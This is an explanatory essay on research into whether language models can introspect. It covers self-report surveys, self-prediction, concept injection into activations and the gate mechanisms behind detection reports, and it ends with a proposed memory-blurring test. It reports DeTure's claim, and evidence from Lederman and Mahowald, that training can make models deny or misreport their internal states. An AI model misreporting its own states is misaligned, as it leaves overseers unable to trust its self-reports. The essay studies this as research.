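Hampton's own experiment is at the bottom of the table because the monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, and they coped at once with new pictures and new conditions. The rats also decided early, but nobody tested them with new sounds, so they could have learned which sound lengths to avoid.

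Hampton also controlled what the monkeys knew. When he showed no picture, he could be sure they had nothing to remember, and did not have to infer this from their mistakes. David Washburn and his colleagues controlled memory more directly, using magnetic pulses to disrupt a monkey's memory of something it had just seen. The monkey appropriately declined to answer, although nothing on the screen could have shown it that its memory was gone. Carruthers could still say that the monkey looked for an answer, found none and expected to fail.

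## Do language models know their own internal states?

Experimenters can only watch what a monkey does when it is unsure, but they can ask a language model about its internal states in plain English. Even a fluent answer is weak evidence of those states, because people have written many descriptions of doubt, hunger and boredom, and a model trained on them can produce another without being in any such state. Companies then train their models further, which can also change how the models describe themselves.

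*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) compared the self-descriptions of 115 models in 4,595 conversations. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment" and answered it. It then described what its thinking had been like and rated it on 16 scales, such as one from "automatic" to "intentional". At both stages, 84 of the 115 models denied having preferences or experiences at most a quarter of the time, but others gave very different answers.

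| Model | Denials when choosing a prompt | Denials in the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 models | 82–95% | 82–95% |

DeTure concluded that companies train models to misreport themselves, because even a model that denies having preferences will choose a prompt. But a model may choose one only because somebody asked it to, so the denial could be true. The survey also described research on introspection and encouraged honest self-report, which may have made some models more likely to claim experiences. DeTure also did not observe the training. Still, GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have gained or lost an inner life between the first question and the last. Its answers seem to depend on its training and the wording of the question, so its denials are no better evidence than another model's claims.

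### What would count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using only the text the model receives. They think it must also require *second-order computation*, where the report comes from a state of the model that represents another of its states.

Their example of a simple rule shows why privileged access is not enough. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Suppose the overall size of one list is normally between 40 and 60, and that tampering with the model raises it above 80. A programmer could add a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size passes 70. The rule would be right every time, and it would use information that is not in the text. But it would not represent the model's state, just as a fuse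 that blows when the current is too strong does not represent the state of the circuit.

Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program might use a price and a tax rate to calculate a bill. A reflective program can also get a description of the values in its own memory, for example that one of them is a whole number, and act on it. Language models always use their activations, just as the ordinary program uses the price. A model that judges a film review to be positive uses its activations to do so, but it is judging the review, not itself.

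The threshold rule therefore senses the model's state without apprehending it. An animal that declines a test when some internal signal is weak may be doing the same.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about very short answers. For example, the researchers might ask a model for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have said "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

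The researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. They then tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's own behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

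The models may have done this by *self-simulation*, which means working out their answer internally and then reading off its second letter. A person asked the same question can silently finish the sentence and spell the word. She has information that an onlooker lacks, but she only has to think about a mountain, not about her own thinking. Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since they could hardly compose the whole story before producing their first word. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

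A model might also predict itself better than an outsider does just because the outsider is a different kind of model. A woman's identical twin can often predict her better than a stranger, without having any access to her mind. Song, Hu and Mahowald raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

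A related dispute concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then estimate its own temperature. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and correctly reported that the setting was low. Comsa and Shanahan called this introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the report was true and was caused by the setting.

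A model could guess that its temperature was low from a plain sentence it had written, but so could anyone else who read the sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues found that models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than they judged another model's. A person who works out that she is tired from her messy handwriting is using evidence available to anyone who sees the page. Song and colleagues therefore reserve the word "introspection" for a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

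Later evidence for self-prediction comes from models without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to predict, for example, the fifth word of a reply they had not yet written. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The twin objection applies here too, because the other models were not close copies of the models they predicted.

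Their most interesting result came from asking GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning in words, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose if it did reason. Its predictions were closer to its later, reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. A further experiment on Qwen3-32B suggests an explanation other than foresight about its own thinking. Asking that model for a prediction made it spread its attention over more of the dilemma, and copying this pattern of attention into a run with an immediate answer produced 23.9% of the difference between the prediction and the immediate answer. The researchers suggest that the question leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly. Similarly, if you ask a friend what she would decide after thinking a problem over, she may simply read it more carefully.

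### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Binder's models predicted what they would do. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can also describe what drives their choices. They invented 100 characters with random preferences and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes. A weight between −100 and +100 determined how much each attribute mattered to him.

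Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 60 and size a weight of −20, and is choosing between two condos that differ only in these attributes. The first scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for size, so it is worth 60 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.5 = 44 to him. The second scores 0.4 and 0.1, so it is worth 22, and he picks the first. The models were shown many such choices but never the weights.

The researchers used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each character and report how heavily they weighed each feature.

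| Correlation with the weights that guided the models' choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports accounted for 25% to 29% of the variation (the squared correlation) after training on choices and about 55% after the further training. The researchers tested the further training on characters they had left out of it. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer dark condos as light ones. They also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations.

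Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They note that the further training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. But training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models that Macbeth likes light, and a model could recall this fact without monitoring any decision. People do something similar when they rely on knowledge of their own habits to report that they prefer aisle seats. An outsider who saw enough of the choices could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did.

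The reports were also about a character, so knowing that "Macbeth likes light" resembles a reader's knowledge of a person in a novel at least as much as it resembles self-knowledge. A more informative test would be to alter a model's activations to change the weight it gives to light during a single decision, and see whether its report changes too.

### Labels from a model's own activations

In *neurofeedback*, people see a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to recognise or control it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They recorded a model's activations as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", calculated a number from each recording, and converted that number into one of two labels. They then gave the model some sentences with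 their labels and asked it to predict the labels of others. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

However, Singh and colleagues found that the model could have used a shortcut, much as a person could guess which scenes of a film made a friend's heart race by noticing which were frightening. They trained a simple classifier on the representations of the input words before the model had processed them, and it did at least as well as the model. When they made labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

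Although the model failed with meaningless labels, it might still have access to some of its activations and not others, just as people can tell when they are hungry but not how much sodium is in their blood. The classifier's success is the stronger objection, because it shows that a model could have done as well in the original test without privileged access.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues asked models about a conflict between two answers. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might read a passage claiming that the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's layers, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict which group a case belonged to. Singh and colleagues gave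 the same task to a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

| Accuracy in predicting the strength of | The model | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The learned answer in Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| The misleading answer in Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| The learned answer in Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| The misleading answer in Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

The classifier had no indication that there was a conflict. It may have relied on how well known the names were, because models recall facts about famous places better.

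In a better test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the text the same and added activations that represented the misleading answer. The model's reports changed accordingly, which they took as evidence that the model was monitoring its own state. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may have worked out its report from the two names, and that the added activations disturbed this calculation. The experiment shows that the reports depend on something inside the model, but not that the model represents it as a state of its own.

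Tests of control have a similar problem. A model can raise a score based on its activations without any access to them, by writing sentences like those that scored well before. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove this shortcut, partly by scoring the model on sentences that another model wrote, and finds that models have limited control over their activations.

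### Injecting a thought

To be sure that a report depends on an internal state, a researcher can create the state directly. Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). His method, called *concept injection*, has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that roughly represents bread.
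2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its mind, and that this will happen on some trials and not on others.
3. Add a multiple of the bread vector to the activations in one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

If the original activations are h, the vector is v and the strength is α, the new activations are

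h′ = h + αv

A vector in a language model contains thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If h is (2, 1, 0), v is (0.5, −1, 3) and α is 2, then h′ is (3, −1, 6).

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 such trials.

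To test whether injected activations made models more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The models did not say "yes" more often. In successful trials, the model also reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from what it had written about the concept. But when Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

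Lindsey thinks a report is introspective if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, does not rely on the model's own earlier words, and comes from an internal representation of that state. He admits that he did not directly show the last condition. His indirect evidence is that the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether it detected an injected thought. An urge to say "bread" is enough for a model to answer correctly when somebody asks what it is thinking about, but reporting that it has detected an injected thought requires a further step. However, Singh's threshold rule also performs that step, without representing anything as a thought.

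In another experiment, Lindsey began the model's reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model more often called it intentional and even made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model seems to compare what it said with a stored trace of what it had been about to say. This is a real use of privileged access, but a mismatch signal, like the one in a monkey's dopamine cells when expected juice does not arrive, could produce it.

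### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 different concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found that the models could detect an injection without identifying the concept, much as a person who wakes with a start may know that something woke her without knowing what it was. Neither model reported an injection in a small number of trials without one.

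| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, in the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Concepts correctly named, in the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had dimly perceived the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for bread. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, while its correct ones tended to come later. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less if the injection had been in a later layer. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models first register that something is unusual, and that if they then name the concept, it is because the continuing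 injection pushes them to talk about it.

They also found that injections can produce false claims. At one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of its intelligible replies. It said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. For some layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In the best layers, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain the whole result.

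Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting interference with their activations or just anything odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but nobody changed its activations. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", they often called these trials injections. When the researchers added a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly favored the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

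These results are good evidence that the models were not specifically detecting injections, but they do not show that the models fail to represent their own states. A man can know that he is anxious without knowing whether coffee or the news caused it. Similarly, a model that reads that it is obsessed with sushi may end up with unusual activations about sushi, so its report that something is pushing its thoughts would not be entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that recognising a state is different from knowing where it came from.

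### Gates and evidence carriers

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked inside Gemma3-27B to see how it produces these reports. They found parts of the model, called *gates*, that make it answer "no" by default. Earlier in the model, a very large number of *evidence carriers* each respond to a different kind of unusual activity. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

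Suppose a gate has a strength of 10 and the model answers "no" while the strength is above 4. Injecting the bread vector might activate three evidence carriers that lower the strength by 3, 2 and 2. The strength would then be 3, so the model would report an injection. If another concept lowered the strength by only 2, 1 and 1, it would still be 6 and the model would answer "no".

Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates directly. Returning the gates to their normal activity during injections reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore help to cause the reports. Naming the concept depended mostly on different, later parts of the model, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

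The mechanism is more complicated than Singh's rule. It responds to many kinds of disturbance, and in 23.3% of the pairs the researchers tested among easily detected concepts, two exactly opposite changes both triggered a report. But it still works like a threshold rule, because it adds up signs of unusual activity until they pass some limit. The false reports do not settle whether the model has a genuine monitor, because a genuine monitor can also produce false reports when it receives a bad signal, just as an inner-ear infection can make a person feel that she is spinning.

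The same research shows that the ability to detect injections depends heavily on training. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, another model, could tell the difference after training on pairs of answers in which one was better, but not after training on good answers alone. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity in Gemma associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%.

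The blogger vgel, in *qwen introspection*, likewise described a small Qwen model that denied detecting an injected thought about a cat. Vgel thought training had convinced the model that it could not introspect. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models answered "no" to a real injection, "yes" had often become much more likely in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it. DeTure was therefore right to suspect that training can make a model's denials unreliable, at least for this kind of state.

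### Is functional introspection enough?

Lindsey claims only that models have some *functional* introspective awareness, meaning that they can sometimes report their internal states accurately and that those states cause the reports. He does not claim that models have experiences, and he calls the ability "highly unreliable". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends a similar view. It keeps the visible text the same, changes the model's activations at different positions, and tests whether the reports follow these changes. It concludes that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it. Keeping the text the same addresses the objection that a model might get the answer from the text, but not the objection that it might be using the threshold rule, which also follows changes in activations.

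Defenders can also point out that human introspection may be no better. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right gave reasons that had nothing to do with position, and Lederman and Mahowald think people may similarly notice that something is unusual and then make up an explanation. Carruthers has argued that we learn about many of our own thoughts by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily have introspection of that kind. They criticize the claim that a model has a special capacity to inspect its own states.

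Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that researchers disagree about what metacognition means in language models and whether the models have it. Reflective recognition requires more than a true report, so the best way to look for it is to test what else the model can do with the information.

Research published since the summer of 2026 has not settled the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but not reliably. Most of the experiments used models that are now at least a year old. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, although ability and introspection were not closely related among the others. The low scores may therefore underestimate what newer models can do, and Gemma's results suggest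 that they underestimate the older models too.

### A test to separate sensing from apprehending

Someone who cannot read a road sign might think the sign is blurred. If she asks a friend to read it, she probably thinks the problem is her own eyes. Researchers could test whether a language model can make the same distinction about its memory.

Suppose a model reads eight facts about made-up people, such as that Orla keeps bees and Tomas repairs clocks. It stores activations for each word and draws on them later. The test would then go as follows:

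1. The researchers choose one fact at random and blur its stored activations, so that the model usually gets a question about it wrong. The text stays the same.
2. They tell the model which person the next question will be about. Before seeing the question, the model can choose to answer it, for three points if it is right, or skip it for one point.
3. The model predicts whether a *fresh copy* of itself, which has read the same text and has undamaged activations, would answer correctly.
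4. It makes the same prediction about a *linked copy*, which has to work from the model's own stored activations.
5. It may reread one of the eight facts before the questions begin, and chooses which.

If the model has a 25% chance of answering correctly about a blurred fact, answering is worth 0.75 points on average, so it should skip the question. If it has a 90% chance with an intact fact, answering is worth 2.7 points on average, so it should answer. The model does not have to say anything about having experiences, so training to deny them should matter less.

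The text contains no clue about which of the eight facts is blurred, so an outsider who read it could pick the right one only 12.5% of the time. The fresh copy of the model could do no better. This also answers the twin objection, because no outside predictor could be more like the model than a copy of it.

The researchers would need two further controls. In one, they would enlarge some stored activations without damaging the memory, to test whether the model was responding only to their size. In the other, they would garble one fact in the text itself, so that the fresh copy could not read it either. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses a related design with models that process images, asking them to name both the object in an image and any thought a researcher has injected.

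The two copies are the most important part of the test. A model that detects only that questions about Orla are hard should predict that both copies will fail. To predict both results correctly, it has to use its own state to predict the linked copy's result but not the fresh copy's, which requires knowing whose state it is.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model skips questions about blurred and intact facts equally often. | There is no sign that it senses the state of its memory. |
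| It skips questions about blurred facts, but also those about intact facts with larger activations. | It responds to a side effect, like the threshold rule. |
| It skips only questions about blurred facts, and expects both copies to fail. | It senses its state but treats the difficulty as belonging to the question. |
| It skips only questions about blurred facts, and expects both copies to succeed. | It senses its state but cannot use it to make predictions. |
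| It skips only questions about blurred facts, and expects the fresh copy to succeed and the linked copy to fail. | There is strong evidence that it apprehends the state as its own. |

The last result would be convincing only if the model achieved it without training on the two copies, because with enough training it could learn a separate response for each. The model should also choose to reread the blurred fact and predict that the fresh copy will fail when the text itself is garbled.

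If a model did all this, researchers could look for the signal behind its choices. Changing one signal might alter what the model skips, what it rereads and what it predicts about the linked copy, but not what it predicts about the fresh copy. That would be good evidence that the model uses a single representation for several purposes. If each choice depended on a different signal, the model would more likely have separate skills, each of which only senses the state of its memory.
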